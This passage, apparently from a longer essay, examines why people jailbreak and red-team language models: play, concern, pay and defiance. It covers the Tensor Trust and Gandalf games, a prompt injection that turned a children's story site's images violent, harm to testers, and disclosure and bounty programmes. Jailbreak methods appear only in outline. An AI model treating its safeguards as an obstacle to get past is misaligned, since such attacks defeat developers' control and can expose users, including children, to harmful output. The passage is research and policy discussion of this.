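Someone who attacks a model for fun may not want anything in particular from it, whereas a curious tester wants an answer. P20, a participant Inie and colleagues interviewed, said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" The participants enjoyed at least three things: messing about with no plan, beating a set challenge, and performing for other people. But attacking a model can also be distressing, sometimes for people who enjoyed it.

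### Messing about, winning and performing

P13 wanted Tom Bombadil to fight but was happier when he hugged instead, which shows play without a fixed aim. Inie and colleagues think unexpected replies add a lot to the fun, even when the tester misses the original goal. This kind of play is hard to fail at because a strange reply gives the tester something to work with next. Testers would probably have no fun with a model that answered every odd request with the same polite refusal.

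They also suggest that this taste for tinkering may explain why they found far fewer women than men, since other studies have repeatedly found that women express less interest in tinkering with technology. Recruitment may be another reason, because only four of the twelve practitioners they approached who were not men agreed to an interview. The other eight may have liked tinkering but not wanted to spend an hour on a video call about it.

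P15 enjoyed something more competitive. He said that jailbreaking "has become a game", in which the player tries to make the model generate anything he wants. Participants described several such games, each with a target the player knows beforehand, such as getting the model to give a drug recipe, suggest crimes or recommend cannibalism. A target helps people get started. P10 said that much of the difficulty with a language model is knowing what to ask it for, but that once he had an actual goal, "I'm full of ideas". Players have no practical use for most of what they get the model to produce, such as a prescription for human flesh as medicine.

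P11 used to do improvised comedy and saw attacking models as a continuation of it. For him, the play included "the whole cycle" of publishing the result, seeing how people responded and answering them. P19 also compared his group chats to improvised comedy. A performer needs a result that other people will enjoy, but it doesn't have to break any rules. One participant asked ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw it. Attention on that scale is also a reward, so it can be hard to tell whether a performer enjoys performing or the attention it brings.

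### Why a safeguard can make a chatbot more fun

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. If golfers only wanted the ball in the hole, for example, they could carry it there. They agree to use clubs because without that rule there would be no golf.

The student who wanted a laugh from the tax chatbot could more easily have read about tax evasion in a newspaper, or asked a model without safeguards. Someone who instead spends an hour persuading a chatbot is treating its safeguard as part of the game, much as a golfer treats the distance to the hole. Without the safeguard, the chatbot would produce the same paragraph at the first request, and there would be no game to play. P28 likewise described prompt engineering as getting a model to do what you want, and red teaming as getting it to do something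 you want but its creators don't. Among the metaphors for the models that Inie and colleagues collected from participants, the most common was a fortress, with walls to get around and a guard to get past.

Suits's definition doesn't fit every case. An obstacle is unnecessary only for someone who doesn't need what it blocks. About half of the jailbreakers in the British survey wanted the information the chatbot had refused to give, so for them the refusal may just have been in the way. P13 was no longer overcoming an obstacle by the time he got to the hugs. Golfers also agree on their obstacles, whereas a developer adds a safeguard to keep people out and may not know that anyone treats it as a game.

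If a safeguard creates the game, a better safeguard should make a better game, but only up to a point. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who studied climbers, chess players and surgeons, used the word "flow" for being so absorbed in an activity that you lose track of time and of yourself. He found that people are most likely to experience flow when they have a clear goal, can see at once how they are doing, and face a challenge that roughly matches their skill. They become anxious when the challenge is far beyond their skill and bored when it is far below.

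Attacking a chatbot can meet all three conditions. "Get the model to recommend cannibalism" is a clear goal, the reply comes within seconds, and a tester who finds one target too easy can pick a harder one or switch to a better-defended model. P07's hour or two in a "trance state" sounds a lot like flow, although nobody measured it. But testers get less informative feedback than a climber, who knows which hold he missed when he falls. After a refusal, a tester often can't tell whether the attempt nearly worked.

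### Games that collect attacks

Several researchers and companies have built games that put this enjoyment to use. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes a web game that simulates a bank. Each player writes instructions telling a language model to say "access granted" only to someone who enters a secret code. Other players, who can't see the instructions or the code, try to get the model to say the words anyway. A successful attacker steals part of the defender's money, and the defender earns a little when an attack fails. Defenders can't win by making the model refuse everybody, because it must still accept the code. Because the target is two words, a computer can judge every attack instantly, which gives players the quick feedback that flow requires.

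Soon after the release, the designers noticed that players at the top of the leaderboard were reusing old attacks on poorer players with weak defences. To encourage more varied attacks, they divided accounts into three ranks and restricted how players could attack lower-ranked accounts. Some players had to write their attacks without vowels, a clear example of an unnecessary obstacle.

Players submitted 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defences. Of the attacks, 69,906 were distinct, so about 45% were repeats. In the last section, repeating a trick that already works was evidence against curiosity as the motive. That evidence is weaker here, because players could earn more money by repeating an attack and because they copied each other. They studied the attacks that had succeeded against their own accounts and used the best ideas on other players. Over nine weeks, the most popular approach changed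 from just asking, to a particular role-play, to a rare word that the model had trouble repeating. Toyer and colleagues call this spread "viral", and it resembles the group chats that P19 compared to improvised comedy.

The researchers then turned the collection into a test for other models. They discarded near-duplicate defences, selected attacks that had succeeded at least once, paired these at random with good defences, and kept the pairs in which the attack succeeded against at least two of three models. After a final check by hand, they had 1,344 test cases. They also found that some of the players' strategies made it easier to attack real applications unrelated to the game.

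All the players attacked a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023, so the attacks are now mostly of historical interest. The record of how people played is more useful today because it identifies each player by number and gives the time of each attack. Researchers can follow one person's attempts in order and see when they gave up or changed approach. But the record doesn't show why anyone was playing. A person who submitted 300 attacks might have been enjoying the puzzles, trying to come first or doing their own research.

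In Gandalf, which the security company Lakera released in the same year, players face a chatbot instead of other people. They try to get it to reveal a password, and each new level has a stronger defence. Raising the difficulty this way is a simple way to keep the challenge close to the player's skill. Inie later helped create Hacc-Man (2024), which put jailbreaking into an arcade machine, partly to study how people solve problems creatively.

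Tensor Trust and Gandalf both give players a harmless target, a password they can steal without imagining anything cruel. Toyer and colleagues removed the few Tensor Trust submissions that broke their rules, such as those with adult content. Red teamers who try to get a model to produce hate speech or instructions for abuse, however, have to think about that material throughout the attack.

### Playing the abuser

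In April 2026 Jamie Bartlett reported in *The Guardian* that Valen Tagliabue felt euphoric after manipulating a model at length and was crying the next day. Neither Suits nor Csikszentmihalyi offers an obvious explanation for why someone would be distressed after succeeding.

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation in *When Testing AI Tests Us*. They call red teaming "interactional labor". The tester plays a malicious person, works out what harm that person might do, gets the model to help, writes down what happened and starts again. Red teamers have therefore helped to make the horrible things they see, whereas social media content moderators check posts and videos made by other people.

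Pendse and colleagues argue that taking part can itself do damage, drawing on evidence from much more extreme activities. Studies of American veterans found that those who had killed someone had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), even after the researchers accounted for each veteran's exposure to violence. Slaughterhouse workers also suffer intrusive thoughts and higher rates of depression and anxiety.

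Mistreating a chatbot may upset red teamers even though they know it is artificial. As evidence, Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants had to give electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she made a mistake in a memory test. They knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress. They showed some stress even when she communicated only in text, but less than when they could see and hear her, which suggests that a text chatbot is a relatively mild case.

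Pendse and colleagues draw on two accounts of why this might happen. One is moral injury, the guilt and shame that can follow from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's deepest moral beliefs. The other is the distress people feel when they don't match their idea of who they ought to be. On either account, success can hurt testers, because they may not like learning that they are very good at manipulation. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) quotes a red teamer who proposed the motto "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work."

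Tagliabue's euphoria and his tears may therefore have had the same cause. Flow might also explain the delay, since someone who has lost self-awareness can't easily judge what he is doing and may not do so until the next morning. But he may instead have cried from exhaustion, since a long manipulation is tiring whatever its subject. One person's experience can't show which explanation is right.

### What researchers have measured

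Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurements in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They recruited 20 people who had studied at South Korean universities outside Seoul, whose graduates often face prejudice from employers and prospective in-laws. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to get chatbots such as ChatGPT to express that prejudice, and filled in psychological questionnaires immediately before and after.

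Their distress and negative feelings each rose by an average of about one standard deviation of the individual changes, which researchers conventionally call a large effect. They also came to believe that others saw their group less favorably. Their positive feelings and individual self-esteem didn't change detectably.

In interviews afterwards, participants described enjoying the task and being hurt by it. Some found the chatbot's bluntness funny at first but were less amused as its replies became more realistic and closer to their own lives. One was sad about what she read and proud of having pulled off "a complete attack". Another said she had succeeded so well that it made her angry. Some of those who failed were relieved, because a chatbot that wouldn't insult them seemed to be on their side. Fourteen of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed to stop. Five had reactions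 that worried the researchers enough to recommend follow-up support.

These results fit the idea that play turns into strain when the replies start to feel real. P13's hugging woodsman was unlikely to remind him of a real experience such as a job interview. But Kim and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of attacking a chatbot from that of reading insults about oneself for 45 minutes. They chose people who had already been hurt by the stereotype, which probably made the effect larger, and excluded seven applicants with possible symptoms of trauma, which probably made it smaller. They didn't repeat the questionnaires later, so they can't tell from the figures whether anyone felt worse the next day, as Tagliabue did, though nobody reported lasting distress to them.

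For evidence about people who red team as part of their job, Pendse and colleagues rely heavily on *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024). Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 people and interviewed 22, including content moderators and people who label data for AI systems as well as red teamers. Only nine survey respondents and seven interviewees did any red teaming, and only four of those respondents and one of those interviewees did nothing else. One interviewee had to read white supremacist blogs, learn how people talked there and bring it back to the team. Zhang and colleagues report that the better someone was at getting harmful output from a model, the worse they "could feel about themselves". Pendse and colleagues drop the "could" and present this as generally true of red teamers.

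They also list nightmares, intrusive thoughts and poor sleep among the things red teamers report. Some people in the Zhang study described such problems, but nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare across the whole survey, averaging 2.56 on a seven-point scale. People rated their sleep between fair and good. The red teamers worked with the material for a median of 15 hours a week, while most of the survey's respondents worked with it for 30 to 40.

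The reassuring evidence has a similar problem. Pendse and colleagues write that red teamers felt positively about the work in an early study by the AI company Anthropic, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). But the study's survey of feelings covered a different task, in which 15 people reviewed transcripts of attacks. On a scale from 0 to 4, they averaged 0.31 for "upset" and 1.73 for "attentive", and one wrote that the tasks were "so fun". If Pendse and colleagues are right that the harm comes from taking part, reading a transcript should affect people less than carrying out the attack.

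Researchers have much better measurements of content moderators. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied 166 moderators working for international contractors and a smaller sample of American moderators. In each group, about 26% scored above the usual threshold for probable PTSD, and between 42% and 49% scored above the threshold for depression. Trained interviewers also rated the American moderators' PTSD symptoms as much more severe than those of data labellers and technical support workers.

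Gauthier and colleagues suggest that red teamers face similar risks, but this is an inference, and there are good reasons to doubt that the figures for moderators apply to them. Many moderators watch videos of real violence for hours a day for their job. A volunteer tester usually reads text about things that never happened, for an afternoon at most, and can change the subject at any time. However, testers' risk would be higher if taking part is worse than watching. Nobody has compared the two groups in a way that shows which difference matters more.

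Gillespie and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that there was little research on how red teaming affects the people who do it. Like Pendse and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, they worry about these effects, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Jina Suh of Microsoft Research is an author of all three papers.

### Protections and who gets them

Pendse and colleagues borrow their proposed protections from other people who deal with distressing material. Actors "de-role" after a performance by doing something to remind themselves that they are not the character. A red teamer could do this by thinking of the malicious user as a separate person, or by keeping a different username and computer profile for attacks. Red teamers could also debrief together, as actors do, and discuss how an attack felt as well as how it worked. Conflict photographers learn their own warning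 signs, such as drinking more or doubting the point of the job, and cut back when they notice them.

Other proposals are for employers, who could vary people's assignments, hire current or former red teamers to look out for colleagues in trouble, and tell testers which safety features came out of their work. Pendse and colleagues would also like training to treat red teaming as playful, creative work that shows a healthy lack of deference to authority. Enjoyment would then protect testers as well as motivate them. Such training might help someone who worries about having a sinister imagination, but it might do less for someone like Tagliabue, who enjoyed the work at the time.

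Pendse and colleagues report no trial of these proposals with red teamers. Results from content moderators give some idea of what might help. In one study Pendse and colleagues cite, moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, but those who used mental health services were not significantly better off than those who didn't. Neither result shows cause. For example, the moderators who seek out a therapist may already be the most distressed.

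Some testers distance themselves from the material by using attacks they didn't write. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees liked working from a prepared list of prompts because they could think "I didn't come up with this". *PersonaTeaming* (2026) suggests that red teamers might get a similar distance by working through an invented character in the third person. A prepared list seems better suited to employees than to people who attack models for fun, because much of the fun is in inventing the attack.

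Volunteers also have less access to support. Gillespie and colleagues point out that unpaid and crowdsourced testers get only the protections that organisers choose to provide. More than 2,000 volunteers attacked models at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, where therapists were on call. Nobody used them, and the organisers took this as a sign that the event had been safe. Gillespie and colleagues reply that people may not ask for help, because of stigma or because they don't realise they need it. Most of the volunteers may also have been fine. The fact that nobody used the therapists is poor evidence either way, particularly if distress comes a day later, as it did for Tagliabue.

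Someone attacking a chatbot at home has no organiser. Gillespie and colleagues think the informal communities where red teamers swap techniques can also help them recover. For many volunteers, a group chat may be the only support available, though they may find it hard to admit there that a successful jailbreak made them cry.

Ganguli and colleagues told their paid attackers to stay within their own tolerance for risk, avoid any topic they found upsetting, and take breaks to go for a walk or have a cup of tea with a friend. Volunteers can already do all of this without permission. But they have to notice that they need a break before they can take one, and P07 didn't notice that an hour had gone by.

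## Concern about the harm deployed models may do

Many of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed attacked models partly out of concern about what the models might do, or what might happen if nobody attacked them openly. Their concerns ranged from mild to ominous. P13, who laughed at Tom Bombadil's hugs, also worried that a prompt could make a robot take someone's eye out. Testers who want to prevent harm usually need somebody else to act on what they find, unlike those motivated by curiosity or enjoyment.

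### The harms that testers mentioned

Participants most often raised misinformation, automated hacking, and how easily an attacker could get into any system that relies on ordinary language. Inie and colleagues sorted the specific harms by whether the user deliberately sought harmful content and whether the output first reached the user or someone else. They call the person who writes the prompt the "actor" and the person who receives the output the "subject". With a public chatbot, these are often the same person.

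| | Output reaches the user | Output reaches other people |
|---|---|---|
| **User seeks harmful content** | Suggestions of self-harm; ways to evade tax; drug recipes; ideas for crimes; cheating at homework; leaks of personal or other information | Automated hacking; physical injury, such as by a robot that takes written instructions; bullying on social media; phone scams; spam, including messages tailored to the recipient |
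| **User does not seek it** | Suggestions of self-harm; misinformation and reliance on made-up answers; violent or pornographic content, possibly shown to children | Reinforced bias and unequal performance for different groups of people |

The researchers chose "subject" over "victim" because someone who asks how to evade tax and gets a useful answer is not really a victim. The columns show only who receives the output first, so a drug recipe is in the left-hand column even if the user sells the drug.

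P13 thought it mattered a great deal who received the output. If a private chatbot is rude to the one person who provoked it, he said, "who cares, right?" He was more worried about chatbots on social media, which people had tricked into insulting others.

The table is a poor guide to what the whole group feared. P13 or P04 mentioned 12 of its 15 entries. The interviewers didn't ask directly about harms and don't claim that the list is complete. Some entries may not have been fears, since P13 also made a game of getting a model to suggest crimes or ways to evade tax.

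### The children's story website

Someone showed P13 a website that wrote children's stories on request, for example about a princess meeting a frog. A language model wrote the story and prompts for Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written descriptions. The site then displayed the images on the page.

P13 realised that the site was vulnerable to prompt injection. He didn't attack it himself, but he explained the attack to the person who had shown him the site. That person tried it, and the site began producing pictures of people having their heads cut off.

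This case belongs in two cells of the table. The attacker wanted violent pictures and could show them to other people, as a bully or a spammer might. But a child who came across them would see violent content without looking for it. A fault that lets an adult misuse a system can therefore also harm someone who uses it innocently.

The test also produced the kind of picture that made the fault worrying. Putting a tractor in the princess's story would have shown just as well that a visitor could control the images. Mattis's flan recipe was a similarly harmless demonstration.

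### P10 and the developer's control

P10 worried more about control than about any particular output. He didn't want Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, or anyone else to think that Altman could safely keep making more powerful AI because he knew how to control it. He wanted everyone to see that the models "will break down immediately" against a clever opponent.

P10 thought the important question was whether developers can stop an AI from doing something when they try. Testing this doesn't require a dangerous output. If a developer has tried to block drug recipes and a tester still gets one, the attempt has failed, even if the same recipe is in a library book.

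One jailbreak disproves a claim that nobody can get past a safeguard. It is weaker evidence about more powerful systems, because a developer may put little effort into blocking drug recipes and much more into preventing a catastrophe. P10's clever opponent is also a person choosing the model's inputs, and a model that misbehaves when tricked may behave well otherwise. Someone who fears that an AI will act against people on its own therefore needs other evidence as well.

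### Is concern an intrinsic motive?

Inie and colleagues list concern, curiosity and fun as intrinsic motivations. But they define people as intrinsically motivated when they do something because it interests them and they enjoy it, and as extrinsically motivated when they do it "for instrumental or other reasons". Preventing harm is an instrumental reason. If P13 could have phoned developers and persuaded them not to build unsafe applications, his concern would have given him no reason to attack a model.

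They list only professional and social motives as extrinsic, such as getting a job or attention online. They may have classed concern as intrinsic because it brings the tester no personal reward and most participants attacked models in their own time. But neither fact means that testers who act out of concern attack models for the sake of the activity itself.

Concern fits better under another category in self-determination theory, which Ryan and Deci call "identified regulation": doing something because you personally value what it leads to. Their example is a student who willingly does her homework for the sake of her career. A tester who is bored by an attack but carries on to protect users has the same kind of motivation.

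Some testers have mixed motives. P09 found it "kind of exciting" to help steer the technology in a responsible direction, so he valued the result and apparently also enjoyed the work. Reporting a fault only to avoid guilt is closer to introjection.

A tester's motive affects when we should expect them to stop. Someone who is only curious has little reason to run the same prompt 24 times or check an old fault after every update. A concerned tester has a reason to do this tedious work, because the results could help the developer. We should expect them to stop if nobody reads their reports, whereas someone testing only for fun loses nothing when a report is ignored.

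No study has tested this prediction by following testers with different motives. Concern also doesn't seem to be enough to make people methodical. P13, for example, kept his findings in scattered notes and wished he were more disciplined.

### The case for attacking models in public

A concerned tester could tell only the developer about a failure, but many of the interviewees published theirs. The argument for doing so has four premises:

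1. Deployed models have failures that could hurt people.
2. Well-meaning people can find those failures before others abuse them.
3. Publicity leads developers to repair the failures, or leads other people to be more careful.
4. These benefits outweigh the help that publicity gives to abusers.

Deployed models certainly have failures, but many jailbreaks hurt nobody. When the interviewers asked P23 whether any model could be provoked into misbehaving, he couldn't think of a time when his attempts had failed. However, OpenAI (2026) excludes some jailbreaks from its safety bounty, which pays people for reporting faults. A jailbreak doesn't qualify if it only makes a model use rude language or give information that is easy to find with a search engine. Many of the jailbreaks in screenshots people shared in 2022 would be excluded under this rule.

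The story website shows that some failures matter more than others, and developers still have trouble preventing jailbreaks. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic that it knew of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, one of the company's newest models. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable 5 and a related model, as Reed (2026) reports in *Anthropic Pulls Claude Fable and Mythos AI Models After Feds Claim Jailbreak*. Anthropic didn't think the jailbreak justified such a sweeping response. Security experts also urged the government to lift the restrictions, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*. Both models were available again on July 1.

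The first premise is therefore true of some jailbreaks, but people disagree about which ones. Anthropic has proposed a scale for describing how severe a jailbreak is, and notes that developers and governments have not agreed on one.

Well-meaning people can't know that they found a jailbreak before criminals did, because a criminal who finds a useful one has every reason to keep it secret. The argument for looking for jailbreaks still holds if well-meaning people find some before abuse becomes widespread.

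Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) list many failures that outside researchers found in released systems in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. For example, some safeguards were weaker in languages with little training data, and customers could remove others by retraining a model through the developer's own service. The authors argue that companies' safety teams may be too small, and too similar to one another, to anticipate how people around the world will use a model. Their examples do not show that outside researchers find these failures before criminals do.

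Developers' rules can also give criminals an advantage. Researchers who need their accounts for other work may avoid attacks that could get them banned, while criminals can ignore the rules and open new accounts.

Publicizing an attack may not lead to a lasting repair, because models are hard to fix. OpenAI told bounty hunters in 2024 that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". A programmer can often correct the faulty line in an ordinary program, but a developer who trains a model to refuse one form of a request may find that another form still works. Participants in a study by Inie and colleagues saw attacks stop working from week to week, but the researchers note that the strategies behind attacks often outlast the specific techniques.

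Repairs can also make a model worse in other ways. P24 complained of "anodyne waffly answers", and P25 called the unnaturally bland style an "incurable LinkedIn brain condition".

Because models are hard to repair, P13 thought some applications shouldn't be built. He thought prompt injection couldn't be fixed at the time, but a developer who knows about it can still decide not to let a model control anything dangerous. The owner of the story website, for example, could have had a person check each picture before it appeared. Publicizing a weakness can therefore help even if nobody knows how to repair the model.

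Fixing models can make people less cautious. P14 worried that if made-up answers became rare enough, people would forget what they looked like and stop checking for them. The same could happen with prompt injection if easy attacks stopped working but harder ones still worked.

Sceptics can also argue that a private report would get the same repair with less risk, which may be true if only one company is affected. But *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the same failure could affect other companies' models. A private report may also never reach businesses that use the model, such as the story website. A public post can reach all these companies, but also anyone who wants to abuse the failure.

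**Do the benefits outweigh the help to abusers?** P10 published a blog post that collected jailbreaks, most of which other people had found, and added his own analysis. One reader complained that he was making jailbreaking "a new passion" by publicising them, and wished he hadn't written the post. P10 was the only participant who mentioned negative feedback about published work, and he had received it once.

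The reader complained that the post might encourage new attackers as well as help existing ones. In P10's defence, the examples were already public, and many of the newcomers would probably be harmless, like the librarian and the student with the tax chatbot. Some might find and report new failures. But a collection with explanations is much easier to learn from than scattered screenshots. Neither P10 nor the reader could count the abuses or repairs that resulted from the post.

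The fourth premise is much more plausible for some failures than for others. Publishing a way to make a chatbot describe tax evasion in the voice of a pirate does little damage, but a published method for reliably getting help with biological weapons could do far more harm than the publicity could prevent, because one person who used it successfully might be enough to cause that harm.

Coordinated disclosure reduces the risk by giving the developer time, usually 90 days, to act before publication. It works best for fixable failures, because otherwise the attack method will still work when the 90 days are up. Testers can then publish the result without the method, but readers have to take their word for it. That is a serious disadvantage for someone like P10, who wants to persuade people who already trust the developer.

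### Where to send a report

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre et al.) compares 12 systems for reporting AI failures, run by developers, security organisations and public databases, and draws on consultations with 49 experts. Many of the researchers consulted didn't know about the existing channels, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.

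Longpre and colleagues think this confusion is one reason people post jailbreaks on social media, "sometimes irresponsibly". If they are right, some testers publish their results because they couldn't find anywhere better to send them.

The bookkeeper with the tax chatbot could easily have this problem. If the company that runs the chatbot uses another developer's model, both companies may need to know about the fault. The same wording might also work on competing models, and each developer would have its own reporting form.

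FLARE-AI is also the name of a form the researchers built to solve this problem. People reporting a failure first state whether it has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form redirects those who answer yes to the last question, because possessing or submitting such evidence can be illegal. Everyone else has to fill in only six fields but can complete up to 30. They can then send one report to several developers, security agencies and databases, or download it and send it themselves.

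The form accepts any kind of flaw, not just conventional security faults. In this it follows a 2025 proposal by Longpre and co-authors for third-party flaw disclosure, in which people outside the company report flaws. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real failures they had found, and the designers changed the form in response. The designers haven't yet shown that it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

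Developers' own reporting channels accept only some of the failures that concerned Inie and colleagues' participants. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public safety bounty that accepts prompt injections against agents, which are models that can take actions for a user. The attack must make the agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information, which covers part of what worried P13. It must also work at least half the time, so a failure that occurs 12 times in 100 wouldn't qualify, even if millions of people used the agent.

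Jailbreaks are outside the programme's scope. OpenAI invites researchers to apply for occasional private campaigns on particular harms, and in July it made the one on biological risks permanent (OpenAI, 2026). It may also consider other failures if they lead directly to harm and it can take specific steps to fix them. The second condition seems likely to exclude many of the failures that are hardest to fix. OpenAI also leaves jailbreaks out of its policy for assigning numbers in the standard public list of software vulnerabilities, though it encourages people to report them elsewhere.

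Anthropic has several channels for reporting jailbreaks. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives one email address for them, and the policy for its security bounty gives another. Its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for universal jailbreaks (those that work consistently across many harmful requests) that concern biological threats. Anthropic also has a private programme, whose members must all sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. The agreement might suit the bookkeeper, but it would prevent P10 from freely using his results to change the public's mind.

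The disclosure policy also lists red teaming and adversarial testing of models as out of scope. Anthropic therefore welcomes reports of jailbreaks under a policy that doesn't cover the testing people usually need to do to find them.

Even researchers who find the right address may not get a reply. In their 2024 safe harbour paper, Longpre and colleagues reported that the chance of a response varied dramatically between companies. They also reported researchers' strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to join its access programmes. They based this on informal conversations among themselves and with other colleagues, and acknowledge that they heard only from people who had gone ahead with such research. Volunteers without contacts at a company could easily have a harder time, and may be the first to conclude that reporting is pointless.

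### Protection from lawsuits

Concerned testers may also risk legal trouble or the loss of their accounts. In 2024, when most major developers' terms of service prohibited jailbreaking, Longpre and his co-authors proposed a safe harbour. They worried about two American laws in particular. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits for accessing a computer without authorisation, and part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them for getting around technical measures that protect copyrighted works. It was unclear how far either law applied to attacks on models. Longpre and his co-authors noted that when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI accused the newspaper of hacking because of how it had investigated the model.

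Researchers asked developers to make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who followed its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise their accounts, provide a transparent appeals process and restore any account it had wrongly suspended. Researchers would have to report failures promptly, respect other people's privacy, avoid harming users and keep the details confidential for an agreed period.

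A company can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution this way, so the authors suggested that governments provide separate protection. Three of them, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, made the case to American policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024).

Motives matter because the protection depends on good faith. The proposal adapts a definition from the US Department of Justice, under which a researcher's only purpose must be the "good-faith testing, investigation, and/or correction" of a flaw. Someone who wants to make a chatbot insult a friend would have trouble meeting that definition. It is harder to judge whether someone like P13, who enjoyed the activity and worried about harm, would meet it.

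Distinguishing goals from motives may help, since P13 could make finding a flaw his only goal in a particular test and still enjoy looking for it. Nobody else can observe his motives, so he would need to show this through his conduct. Reporting the flaw quickly and demonstrating it harmlessly would be better evidence of good faith than a viral screenshot of a beheading.

The authors also objected to companies deciding for themselves who had acted in good faith. Anthropic still reserves "final and sole discretion" over this in its security bounty policy, though it says it will generally presume good faith if people follow the policy. After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety, but the authors thought it was still unclear which activities this covered.

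In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes for other businesses, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing. They also promise to grant researchers limited exemptions from their terms of service and to support researchers if somebody else makes a claim against them. The safe harbour is voluntary and covers only systems that the company owns or controls. If the owner of the story website adopted it, for example, testers might still need permission from the developer of the underlying model.

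The Department of Justice has had a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research since 2022. But HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For instance, a volunteer who gets a chatbot to give dangerous medical advice may have found a safety problem but no security flaw.

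### Losing an account

A volunteer is perhaps more likely to face a ban than a lawsuit. The 2024 proposal reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. It gives details of only one case, to protect the other researchers' anonymity. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the proposal who was investigating whether the generator's pictures copied existing work.

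Careful testing may make a ban more likely. Anthropic lists repeated violations of its usage policy as a reason for banning an account. The bookkeeper might need to make the same forbidden request dozens of times to find out how often it works, and the company's monitoring could mistake this for persistent abuse. The policy's rules on computer attacks exempt authorised security research, but someone who jailbreaks a model without an invitation may not have that authorisation.

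Anthropic banned about 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). It received about 35,000 appeals and overturned about 1,000 bans, or about one for every 35 appeals. The figures cover all users, so they don't show how many banned accounts belonged to testers or whether testers' appeals succeeded more often than other people's.

A company can mistake legitimate research for abuse. On October 23, 2026, a security researcher known as log4j announced that OpenAI had banned him for "cyber abuse". He said he had only been using its tools to study the software in his own Samsung television. OpenAI restored his account after 11 days and apologised, as 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) reports. An OpenAI researcher had already said publicly that the boundary was hard to draw and that the company had never meant to forbid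 this kind of work.

Log4j wasn't attacking a language model, and his case was easier than a jailbreaker's because OpenAI agreed that he had broken no rule. He was also well known, and people had argued online about the ban before the company reversed it. A volunteer with no followers would have had to rely on the appeals process.

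## Pay, recognition, defiance and wanting the refused answer

People who attack models out of curiosity, for fun or out of concern often have other reasons too. In VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024), the pseudonymous Pliny the Prompter, later Pliny the Liberator, says he jailbreaks models because he hates being told he can't do something, enjoys beating large teams of researchers, wants people to see that safeguards don't work, and likes what the models produce without them. He also does some red teaming for money.

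### Pay and careers

Among the people Inie and colleagues interviewed, P21 mentioned "monetary incentives", and P07 said he wanted somebody to hire him, an answer he called banal. P02, who has a doctorate, said that to keep working in natural language processing he had "better start understanding what is going on here quick".

P07 has a reason to publish his good attacks, because they can only get him a job if an employer sees them. P02 can learn what he needs in private. Anyone watching P02 would probably think he was just curious, and might only find out otherwise if he changed fields and lost interest.

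Volunteers had few ways to earn money from a jailbreak in 2022. Developers now pay bounties for some jailbreaks, and the sums have risen. Anthropic once offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, then up to $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* in May 2025, and now offers up to $35,000. In July 2026 OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak on biology to $50,000.

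OpenAI's public safety bounty, which excludes ordinary jailbreaks, pays up to $7,500, according to the journalist Tom Quinn. The company pays much more for conventional software flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the higher rates come with a five-tier loyalty scheme that gives researchers larger bonuses as they move up.

| Programme | What it pays for | Highest reward |
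|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety | A new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, biology | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set biology challenge | $50,000 |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents and certain other faults | $7,500 |
| OpenAI, security | Flaws in software such as ChatGPT and Codex | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |

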